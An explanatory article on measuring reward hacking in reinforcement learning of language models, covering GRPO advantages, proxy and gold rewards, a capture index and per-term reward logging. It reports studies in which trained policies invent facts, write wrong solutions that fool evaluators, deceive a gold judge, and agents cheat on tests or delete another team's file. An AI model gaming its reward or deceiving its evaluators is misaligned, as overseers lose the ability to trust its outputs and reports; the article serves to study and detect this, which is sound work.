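# Tracking which parts of a reward a model exploits during reinforcement learning

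## What it means for a policy to exploit part of its reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of on examples of the right output. The model writes a response, a scoring procedure gives it a score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. After a large language model has learned to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning to make it more helpful in conversation or better at mathematics and programming. The score is nearly always a stand-in for something harder to measure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the usual examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests for working code. A model can learn to raise the stand-in without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. Anyone watching a training run has to ask whether this is happening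 and which part of the score the model is exploiting.

### One step of training

Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method, a step begins with the policy writing several responses to the same prompt. A scorer gives each response a reward. The algorithm then computes each response's advantage, which is how much better it scored than the rest of its group:

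$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. The update makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, with a stronger effect when the advantage is larger in magnitude. GRPO also clips the update to limit how far a single batch can move any response's probability.

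A separate penalty limits drift over the whole run. It uses the KL divergence between the policy $\pi_\theta$ and a frozen reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this training began:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the policy increasingly favours responses that the reference policy rarely produces. The training objective subtracts this divergence times a weight $\beta$. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) describes one half of the objective as encouraging responses with above-average rewards in their group and the other half as penalizing divergence from the reference.

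Suppose the scorer adds 1 point for a correct answer and half a point for heavy formatting (headers, bold type, bullet lists). The policy answers a math problem four times.

| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, formatted | 1.5 | +1.34 |
| Correct, plain | 1.0 | +0.45 |
| Wrong, formatted | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| Wrong, plain | 0.0 | −1.34 |

Both correct responses become more likely here, so the update favors correctness. On a harder problem, the policy might get all four answers wrong, two with formatting and two without. The rewards are then 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A wrong answer with headers now gets more than twice the advantage that a plain correct answer got on the easier problem. Likewise, when all four answers to a very easy problem are correct, the plain ones get −1. Dividing by the standard deviation scales up whatever reward differences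 remain within a group, and formatting is the only difference when the answers are all right or all wrong.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains that the update depends on the spread of rewards within a group, so a group with equal scores contributes almost nothing, no matter how many of its responses were wrong. Because of the half point, the policy learns formatting from the hard problem, from which it would otherwise have learned nothing.

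In the version of GRPO that *DAPO* (2025) describes, every token in a response gets the same advantage. When a correct, formatted answer gets an advantage of +1.34, that value applies to its headers as well as its reasoning.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and reward hacking

The proxy reward is the score that training raises. A gold reward is a more trusted measure of the same goal, which developers use to check the model but not to train it. It might come from human experts, a hidden set of tests or a stronger model acting as judge. A gold reward can still be wrong. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from a different model family as its gold reward and warns that this judge is not ground truth.

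Most proxy rewards for language models come from a learned reward model, a test suite or a rubric. A reward model is a network that developers train on human or AI preferences between pairs of responses so that it can score any response. The scorer in the toy example is a reward model. It learned to give its half point because the people whose choices it was trained on tended to pick tidy-looking answers, although no developer asked for this. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists formatting and an authoritative tone as typical features that reward models learn to favor. Replacing the human raters with an AI judge makes preferences cheaper to collect, but the reward then has the same blind spots as the judge.

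Test suites and answer checkers are narrow, although their pass-or-fail results make them look safer. A checker that compares the final answer with a key rewards a lucky guess as much as a derivation.

A rubric is a list of criteria, which a judge model marks one by one. In *Rubric Dropout* the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is the weighted average

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

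with $s_k$ the mark on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ its weight. Rubrics can fail in two quite different ways, which *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates: the judge may credit a criterion that the response does not meet, or the rubric may leave out something that matters. A stronger judge helps with false credit and does little about omissions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifier errors, has figures for both. Under a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrong grew from 39% to 65% in training. A strong judge showed no such trend, yet judges working without the rubric still preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts.

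Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means earning high proxy reward without achieving the intended goal. The US standards agency NIST similarly describes it as convergence on unintended solutions that provide a high reward. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count a single action as specification gaming if it scores highly and the developers or users did not intend it. Skalse and colleagues give a stricter formal definition, under which hacking occurs only when optimizing the proxy lowers the expected true reward. Whether a run counts as hacked can therefore depend on the definition.

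### Why the total reward curve cannot settle the question

In the toy example the average reward is the share of correct responses plus half the share of formatted ones. Say the policy starts at 50% correct and 20% formatted, for an average of 0.6. Here are three ways for training to bring it to 0.9:

| | Correct | Formatted | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Run A | 80% | 20% | 0.9 |
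| Run B | 50% | 80% | 0.9 |
| Run C | 40% | 100% | 0.9 |

The model really improved in Run A, learned only formatting in Run B, and got worse at mathematics in Run C. The reward curve can look the same in all three runs because it is a single number that depends on two unknowns. The strict definition counts only Run C as hacking. The broader definition, which also counts Run B, is more useful for monitoring, because Run B's training has already been wasted and the curve would not show when the model started getting worse at mathematics, as in Run C.

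Adding the KL curve does not help much, because all three policies have moved away from the reference. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) calls these two curves the standard training dashboard and argues that they don't show when quality is falling. It relies on experiments by Gao and colleagues, who found that past a certain KL divergence the gold reward fell while the proxy kept rising.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a training run in which a legal reasoning model learned to avoid committing to an answer. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.500 to 0.333, or 14 fewer right answers. The KL divergence grew nearly eightfold over the same steps, but only to 0.00725, so a small KL divergence is no evidence of safety. The sample is small, but accuracy fell at each of the three checkpoints as the proxy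 reward rose, and performance eventually dropped on all 16 tasks.

That policy went wrong almost immediately, but the one in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) failed late. Its accuracy improved strongly at first and collapsed only after it had learned to write wrong solutions that led the evaluating model to answer "Yes". The reward kept increasing throughout.

An imperfect proxy does not always end this way. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but preserves the ranking of responses, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group mean. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues, from an analysis of a simplified class of policies, that some reward errors do no harm or even speed up improvement in the true reward. In that analysis, the effect of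 an error depends on which responses gain probability during training, so inspecting the scorer alone cannot show whether the error is harmful.

A gold reward distinguishes the three toy runs, and a response's rent is the amount by which its proxy reward exceeds its gold reward when both are on a standard scale. But a rising proxy curve and a falling gold curve don't show whether training created the hacking. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this pattern a scissor curve and points out that either the model already hacked before reinforcement learning and training failed to correct it, or training created new hacking. In some of its settings, the gains in proxy reward went disproportionately to responses that the gold measure rejected, which favours the second explanation.

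### Four senses of "part"

To repair the reward, one has to know which part of it produced a hollow gain, not just that the gain is hollow. People use "part" to mean at least four things.

Many rewards are sums, and a part can be one term in the sum. Developers may add a correctness check, a style score and a length penalty. A rubric score is also a sum, with one term for each criterion. Terms are the easiest parts to track because the training code already computes each one and can log it. If the total reward rises while the correctness term stays flat, the increase came from other terms.

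A single reward model returns one number, which doesn't show how much of the score came from formatting or anything else. Here, a part of the reward means a feature, a measurable property of the response such as its length, its number of headers or its agreement with the user. To measure how much a feature adds to the score, researchers change the feature, hold the rest of the response fixed and score it again. The feature's effect is the average drop in score when it is removed. A positive effect shows that the policy could exploit the feature, but not that it does. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments in which researchers planted eight biases in judges, and policies never exploited two of them.

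Formatting is sometimes useful, though, and a user who asks for a comparison of six phones probably wants a table. The half point does harm on prompts where the layout has nothing to do with quality, and most of all where the reward model's score no longer tracks correctness. In this sense, the exploited part of the reward is a region, a set of prompts and responses on which the scorer is wrong. Wang and colleagues see the danger in responses unlike those in the evaluator's training data, which strong optimization tends to reach. Measuring a region requires gold labels on a sample of responses, broken down by type of prompt. The sample has to come from the current policy, because a region that the policy never visits does no harm.

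Finally, a part can be a specific loophole. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues deliberately built one by giving models programming problems in which one unit test expects an incorrect output, so a program can pass every test only by being wrong. Each response either uses the defect or doesn't, so there is no gradual effect to estimate. Finding a defect is hard, but counting the responses that use it is then simple.

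One exploit can fit all four descriptions. Suppose the developers in the toy example add an answer checker to the reward model's score, and the policy starts writing wrong answers to hard problems under the bold heading "Verified answer".

| Part | The exploit in those terms | What would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Term | The reward model's score rises and the checker's does not | A separate log of each term |
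| Feature | The reward model pays for bold headings | Scores with and without the headings |
| Region | The reward model overrates wrong answers to hard problems | Gold labels, split by difficulty |
| Loophole | That one heading earns the bonus whatever follows it | A count of responses that contain it |

All four rows are true, and none makes the others redundant. The log of terms would raise suspicion first, but it would contain nothing about headings. The count would be exact, but it would help only someone who had already thought to look for that heading.

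OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how several of the company's models came to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. Users and employees noticed the habit, which had not shown up as a failing evaluation or a spike in a training metric. The company compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that did not. One reward term stood out. It rewarded a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, and it scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. So the term was the Nerdy reward and the feature was creature words. The region seemed narrow at first, since the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions. But as mentions rose under the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it, where that reward had never applied. A habit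 can spread well beyond the region where it was rewarded, and monitoring only that region will miss the spread. The loophole sense of "exploit" fits this case badly, since nothing was broken in the way a defective test is.

Wang and colleagues instead sort exploits into four classes by what they act on: surface features, the reasoning a response displays, the evaluator, or the environment of tests and tools. This is useful for cataloguing exploits, but an exploit's class doesn't determine what to measure, since two exploits in the same class can need different instruments.

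### How common reward hacking is in late 2026

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public series of safety tests by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Its reward hacking test covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), a TechRadar article of December 6 based on the tracker, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models cheat far less than others on complex tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, between 16.6% and 44.1% for the four open-weight models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok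 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order among the leading models means little. Gray Swan also counts behavior other than score-chasing. In one of its examples, an agent frees disk space by deleting a file that another team is still using.

Other tests give much higher figures, sometimes for models from the same companies. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in a July test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents running on six frontier models that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Rogero adds that in June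 the evaluator METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model on its suite of software tasks. Five months later, an OpenAI model had the lowest rate on Gray Swan's list. The tests differ too much for that to count as a trend, but the range of results means no single number can represent the rate of reward hacking.

All these figures describe finished models. The best evidence that reinforcement learning itself raises the rate comes from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who compared four pairs of open-weight models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first reasoning training, as with DeepSeek V3 and R1. The rate of specification gaming rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170% of its starting value, so the largest rise was to 2.7 times the original rate. The 32% rise was in a pair whose starting model had already learned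 from other reasoning models' outputs, and the next smallest was 56%. The rise averaged 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere, perhaps because so much of this training uses coding problems. Some of the rise probably reflects greater ability, since the earlier models had more trouble with the complicated settings and could get stuck before they had a chance to cheat. Each comparison also covers only the models before and after training, so it can't show whether the rate climbs smoothly in between or jumps at some step.

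## Measuring how much of a reward gain is real

Measuring how much of a rising reward is real requires comparing the proxy reward with a gold reward throughout the run. *Rubric Dropout* provides a sensible template. Every 20 steps, the policy answers evaluation prompts unlike its training prompts, and both the training judge and the gold judge grade each answer. The paper plots the gold score, the gap between the two scores, and the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but the gold judge rejects. It also tracks the training reward, because a fix that narrows the gap may do so only by slowing learning.

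The routine is easy to set up. It is harder to decide what should serve as the gold reference.

### Choosing a gold reference

A good reference has few errors and, most importantly, shares few with the proxy, because subtracting one score from the other cancels any error they have in common.

| Reference | Cost | Noise | Errors it may share with the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stronger judge | A call or two per response | Borderline cases, order of presentation | Similar training data, the same rubric |
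| Panel from several families | A few calls per response | Somewhat less than one judge | Mistakes common to most language models |
| Fuller test suite | Cheap to run, expensive to write | Very little | Whatever the specification leaves out |
| Held-out tasks | Low once they exist | Few tasks, uneven difficulty | Few, unless the scoring method is the same |
| Human audit | Highest | Small samples, disagreement | Tastes the reward model learned from people |

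Language-model judges have become very cheap. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) paid 29 cents for 2,100 calls to Claude Haiku 5.5 in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. But when the judge saw the same pairs of responses in both orders, it picked the same position both times for 23.8% of the pairs, so its preferred response changed with the order. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the cost but at least exposes those cases.

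Adding judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on language-inference questions that 100 people had labeled. A panel of $n$ judges is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

independent votes, where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli measured 0.391, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 votes and puts a ceiling of 2.6 on any number of similar ones. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, and the best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports 2.6 votes from 21 judge configurations on e-commerce data, though there the panel did beat every member. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a judge from a new family is worth more than a new prompt for an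 old one. By Kohli's formula, three judges already give 1.7 votes.

For code, a fuller test suite provides a repeatable check. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on the original tests for a set of short programming problems with training on a hardened suite. The leaky original tests gave 8.37 points of extra reward, with no measured change in ability on held-out problems. However, the researchers found that only about half of the programs that earned reward from the leaky tests and failed the hardened ones were wrong, so a strict suite can exaggerate the hacking. Letting a model write the extra tests is also risky. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit in which 61.9% of such tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

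*SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents tests that exercise features one at a time and holds back tests that combine features as a real user would. Every frontier agent scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but the gap between visible and held-out scores grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The benchmark counts the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too harsh, since an honest but weak programmer would also fail more of the combined tests. A gap that widens during a training run is better evidence of reward hacking than a gap that is merely large.

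Human audits are imprecise at affordable sample sizes. A rate near 50% measured on 100 responses has a standard error of five percentage points. People are also better at noticing that something odd is happening than at estimating how often it happens.

Any reference needs rechecking late in the run. *Checking the Checkers* describes a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

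### Gold curves since 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first measured carefully how the two curves separate. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the humans. It labeled pairs of responses, smaller proxy reward models learned from those labels, and a policy then trained against each proxy. The gold score peaked and then fell as the proxy kept rising, and for reinforcement learning it followed

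$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $\alpha$ reflects the early gains and $\beta$ how quickly they erode. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their peak came later and higher. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy and worked much like stopping early.

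Plain noise can't explain the fall in gold reward. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, gold reward still rises on average with each extra point of proxy reward. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data.

Later work has changed this picture in two ways. The fall is not inevitable: the leaky tests above bought reward without lowering measured ability, and Wang, Du and colleagues found that gold levels off under an ordinary KL penalty. The safe amount of optimization also depends on how much preference data stands behind the proxy, a relationship that Gao and colleagues could not pin down. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gold gain grows roughly as

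$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

with $M$ the number of preference comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence the policy may spend. Once $K$ passes $\log M$, further optimization mostly risks exploiting the proxy. The logarithm makes data a slow remedy. Taken at face value, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the ceiling by about 9%. The fit was excellent, but the experiments selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy and did not use reinforcement learning.

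### Calculating rent

Proxy and gold scores come in different units. Wang, Du and colleagues put them on one scale by subtracting each scorer's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both measured on responses written before reinforcement learning. The rent of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is then

$$\rho(x,y) = z_p(x,y) - z_g(x,y)$$

with $z_p$ the standardized proxy reward and $z_g$ the standardized gold reward. To describe a whole run, they compare the average gains since the start in what they call the capture index:

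$$\text{CI} = 1 - \frac{\Delta z_g}{\Delta z_p}$$

Suppose the proxy has risen by 1.0 standard deviation and gold by 0.45. Average rent has grown by 0.55, and the index is 1 − 0.45/1.0, so 55% of the gain is rent. At a later checkpoint, the proxy gain has reached 1.4 and the gold gain is still 0.45. The index has risen only to 0.68, although all of the last 0.4 was rent. It is therefore useful to compute the index between neighboring checkpoints as well as from the start. Between these two checkpoints, it is 1.

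An index above 1 means gold has fallen, and one below 0 means gold has risen more than the proxy. The index is unreliable when the proxy has barely moved. For example, if the proxy has gained 0.05 and gold has gained 0.04 ± 0.03, the index could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Wang, Du and colleagues therefore compute it only once the proxy has gained at least 0.25.

A positive index doesn't prove that the policy has found an exploit, either. Their proxies correlated with gold at about 0.71. At that correlation, picking higher-scoring responses from the starting policy should raise gold by roughly 0.71 standard deviations for each standard deviation of proxy, which gives an index of about 0.29. When they picked the best of many samples, the index was between 0.24 and 0.37, so a value well above that range needs another explanation.

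### Fabrication under one reward model, deflection under another

The main experiment trained small Qwen and Llama policies, of 1 to 2 billion parameters, against reward models built from the same two families. All the reward models learned from one pool of preference pairs. The Qwen reward model got fewer pairs so that it and the Llama one picked the better response equally often (79.8% of held-out pairs). Gold was the average of two larger reward models, which agreed with each other on 91.4% of pairs and with judges from an unrelated family on about 86%. Each run lasted 600 steps with a KL penalty. Every 10 steps the policy answered 500 evaluation prompts, and gold also scored a tenth of the training samples without affecting the reward.

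Between 41% and 66% of the proxy gain was rent. To see what the policies had learned, the researchers asked them 300 factual questions and about 300 more about studies, laws and towns that don't exist.

| Policy | Trained against | Capture index | Facts correct | Facts unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | (before training) | | 41% | 10% | 83% |
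| Qwen | Qwen reward model | 0.41 | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama reward model | 0.43 | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | (before training) | | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen reward model | 0.61 | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama reward model | 0.66 | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen reward model scored confident specifics higher than honest uncertainty, and its policies made things up nearly every time. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to displays of diligence, and its policies began explaining how to look up the answer. Saying that the Qwen reward model taught fabrication slightly overstates its effect, since both policies already fabricated in most cases, and the Llama reward model changed behavior far more.

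The two capture indices for the Qwen policy are almost equal, although the behavior behind them is nearly opposite. The index measures how much of the gain is not real, but it doesn't help explain why. The gold curve also did not reflect one policy's drop from 35% to 2% accuracy on a separate set of factual questions. The curve never fell more than about 0.1 standard deviations below its peak.

The index can also change during training. In the first run of the Qwen policy against the Qwen reward model, it was 0.07 at step 50 and 0.39 at step 600, and gold was flat after step 370. Someone who checked only at step 50 would have concluded that nearly all the gain was real.

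The size of the rent depended more on the policy than on which reward model it faced, probably because the weaker Llama policy had less real quality to gain. Reward models overrated responses from their own model family by about 0.1 standard deviations, but this gave the policy no extra advantage in training. More preference data helped a lot, lowering the average index for the best of 64 samples from 0.42 with 5,000 pairs to 0.17 with 80,000. The formula of Aouad and colleagues would suggest that data was not yet the limit, though, because best-of-64 selection produces a KL divergence of only about 3 nats (units of the natural logarithm), while $\log 5{,}000$ is 8.5. The formula is a better guide to trends than to the right stopping point for a particular run.

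### Letting gold scores into training

The same team tried letting some gold reward into training through audits. With probability $p$, a response receives, instead of its proxy reward,

$$R = z_g - F\max(0,\ \rho - \tau)$$

which is its gold reward minus a fine for rent above a tolerance $\tau$. Take a response with a proxy score of 2.0 and a gold score of 0.5, and let the tolerance be 1.0. Unaudited, it earns 2.0. Audited with $F = 5$, it earns −2.0, and with $F = 50$ it earns −24.5.

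Gold was no longer a neutral measure of these runs, so two separate judges compared the final responses with those from before training. The first three audit conditions below have the same expected fine, $pF = 1$.

| Share audited | Fine $F$ | Judges prefer the trained policy | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
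| 5% | None | 68.0% | 0.37 |
| 8.2%, targeted | 20 | 73.1% | 0.05 |
| All | None | 75.7% | −0.26 |

Frequent audits with small penalties led to higher win rates than rare audits with large ones, with a gain of 3.9 points for each tenfold increase in audit frequency. Most of the improvement came between audit frequencies of 2% and 5%. Rare, large penalties make the training signal erratic because a few penalized samples dominate each update.

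In the 2% row, the capture index is half that of the unaudited runs, but the judges saw almost no improvement. This matters for monitoring because once a policy trains on gold scores, even occasionally, those scores are no longer independent evidence.

Targeted audits checked responses on which two proxies disagreed by more than a set threshold. Each helped about as much as a random audit, but the rule selected more responses as the policy changed, reaching 8.2% instead of the intended 5%. The researchers also found slightly more responses than expected just below the threshold. The excess was 3.6% compared with random audits, with an interval that narrowly includes zero, so it is at most a hint that policies learn to avoid a fixed rule.

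### A judge's mistake or a rubric's omission

When the reward comes from a rubric, the gap between proxy and gold can come from false credit or from omissions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses two comparisons to separate these causes. Researchers at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong judge in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same responses on the same rubrics. Because only the judges differ in this comparison, the gap must come from them.

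Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and computed the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly credits 20 equally important criteria and the panel rejects 13, the rate is 65%. This rate rose from 39% to 65% under the weak medical judge, and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Requiring a unanimous panel makes these figures conservative. However, the upward trend might overstate the growth in exploitation, because chance flips in the judge's verdicts make up more of the new credits once real improvement slows. HealthBench, an outside benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, supports the main finding. Under the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while under the strong judge the gain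 held.

The judges wrongly gave credit in three recurring ways. In 36% of these errors, the criterion required several things and the response supplied only some of them. In 35%, the judge inferred something the response never stated, and in the rest it accepted a related but different point. A better judge makes fewer of these errors (the weak one made about seven times as many). Splitting compound criteria might be an easy way to prevent the most common kind.

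Neither repair helps when a response actually meets the criteria but is still worse. To measure how often this happens, the researchers had the panel compare responses from before and after training, with and without the rubric. In the strong-judge medical run, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness and 2.91 in conciseness. This is unsurprising, because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, while 8.6% penalized errors or unwanted content. The repair here is to change the rubric by adding criteria against false claims and padding, or by giving such criteria more weight, which the study suggests but doesn't test.

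The reversal may partly reflect the judges' instructions in the comparison without the rubric, which were to count false claims and to prefer a short accurate answer over a long one with several errors. A comparison that gave more weight to coverage would probably have shown a smaller reversal.

The same study offers a check that takes fewer resources than running a panel at every checkpoint. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less probable those responses are under the same policy without the rubric. While that difference shrinks, the policy is still learning to meet the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the difference reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. However, because the measure uses the rubric as the target, it can't detect what the rubric omits.

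### When the gold reference is wrong too

All of these gold references are themselves proxies. Gao and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their set-up could not capture any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. In the Scale AI study, the panel agreed with human experts no better than the strong training judge did, so in the strong-judge runs it was more a second opinion than a more accurate standard. The panel and the strong judge both scored about 80 on a measure where 100 is perfect agreement, and the weak judge scored about 75.

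The proxy score is true quality plus an error $e_p$, and the gold score is true quality plus an error $e_g$, so the measured rent is $e_p - e_g$. If the policy learns to exploit both scorers, $e_g$ rises and the measured rent is too low. If the gold scorer scores a new style lower than it deserves, the measured rent is too high, as with the acceptable programs that failed the stricter tests.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly the measurement can fail. The researchers used one large model as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on its verdicts. When policies were trained against smaller judges that scored responses without reasoning first, the usual pattern appeared, in which the proxy score rose and the gold score eventually fell. This happened whatever the judge's size. When the smaller judges had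 learned to reason from the gold judge's reasoning, the gold score rose too, and a capture index would have counted much of that gain as real. But when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the policy had learned to deceive the gold judge. The policy also scored 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark and fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training.

Gold references are still useful despite this objection, but the proxy should learn no more from the gold judge than necessary. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without the gold judge's reasoning, the gold score once again failed to rise with the proxy score, so the hacking was visible. It also helps to use references that fail in different ways. GPT-4.1 was a different model but still a language model reading the same kind of text, whereas a test suite runs the code. Researchers can test their measuring tools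 by planting a known fault. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by deliberately biasing judges, so no other judge is needed to identify the fault.

Finally, someone should read the responses, particularly when the gold reward changes in a surprising way. In Liu and colleagues' runs, it rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, and a policy with 8 billion parameters ended up ahead of Gemini 2.5 at creative writing. Both results were good reasons to read the responses. The deception appeared throughout the more than 100 examples that the researchers read, so the first ten would probably have revealed it. For a rarer exploit that occurs in 1% of responses, a person has to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

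## Separating the terms of a composite reward

Once the capture index points to a hollow gain, the next step is to find its source. When the reward is a weighted sum, such as correctness plus format plus length, the individual terms are the first place to look. The total reward of response $i$ is

$$R_i = \sum_k w_k\, r_{k,i}$$

with $r_{k,i}$ its score on term $k$ and $w_k$ the weight of that term. The GRPO advantage is then a sum as well, with $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the group's total rewards:

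$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{w_k\,(r_{k,i} - \bar r_k)}{\sigma}$$

Each summand is the part of the advantage that came from one term of the reward. In the four-answer math example, the correct, formatted answer had an advantage of +1.34, of which 0.89 came from correctness and 0.45 from formatting.

### What to log at each step

Four numbers per term are enough for most purposes.

| Quantity | How to compute it | What it is good for |
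|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average over the batch | Seeing which terms the policy already earns |
| Within-prompt variance | Variance across the responses to one prompt, averaged over prompts | Seeing which terms can still affect the update |
| Correlation with other terms | Within prompts, for each pair | Spotting terms that compete or overlap |
| Share of the advantage | The formula below, averaged over prompts | Seeing which term the current update favors |

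The share of term $k$ within a group is

$$s_k = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_k r_k,\ R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

and the shares add up to 1. For independent terms, the numerator is just $w_k^2\,\mathrm{Var}(r_k)$. A share can be negative, which means that the update favors responses that do worse on that term. This can happen to correctness when short answers earn a bonus and tend to be wrong. GRPO rescales every group with any spread to the same variance, so each such group should count equally in the average.

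A term's mean and its share of the update can move in opposite directions. For example, a format term that every response satisfies has a high mean but contributes nothing to the update, most of which may come from a term with a low mean.

Standard training libraries record only some of this. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation lists the average of each reward function and the within-group standard deviation of the total. Swift's *GRPO* page adds a standard deviation for each term, but Swift computes it across all responses in the batch, not within groups as it does for the total. Suppose a policy always uses headers on half of the prompts and never on the other half. The batch-wide variance of the format term is then 0.25, the highest possible, even though all responses to the same prompt get the same format score and the term has no effect on training. Swift can also save every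 response with its score on each term, so users can compute the within-group variance later.

verl-omni's *Training Metrics* page, written for image generators, recommends two further numbers for the total reward: the fraction of groups with no spread and the average spread within groups. A decline in the average usually appears before the fraction jumps. Both would be at least as useful for each term separately.

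*Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (Adams, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) summarizes how far the terms move together in a single number, the summed covariance between pairs of weighted terms divided by the variance of the total. The paper gives the index's range as −1 to 1, but under the paper's formula it can never reach one half. The table of pairwise correlations is easier to read.

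### Equal weights, unequal influence

Suppose a reward gives one point for a correct answer and one for the right format. On every prompt, the policy gets the answer right 2% of the time and, independently, the format right half the time. A pass-or-fail score with success rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, so the variance is 0.0196 for correctness and 0.25 for format. Format therefore accounts for 0.25/0.2696, or about 93%, of the variance in the total reward.

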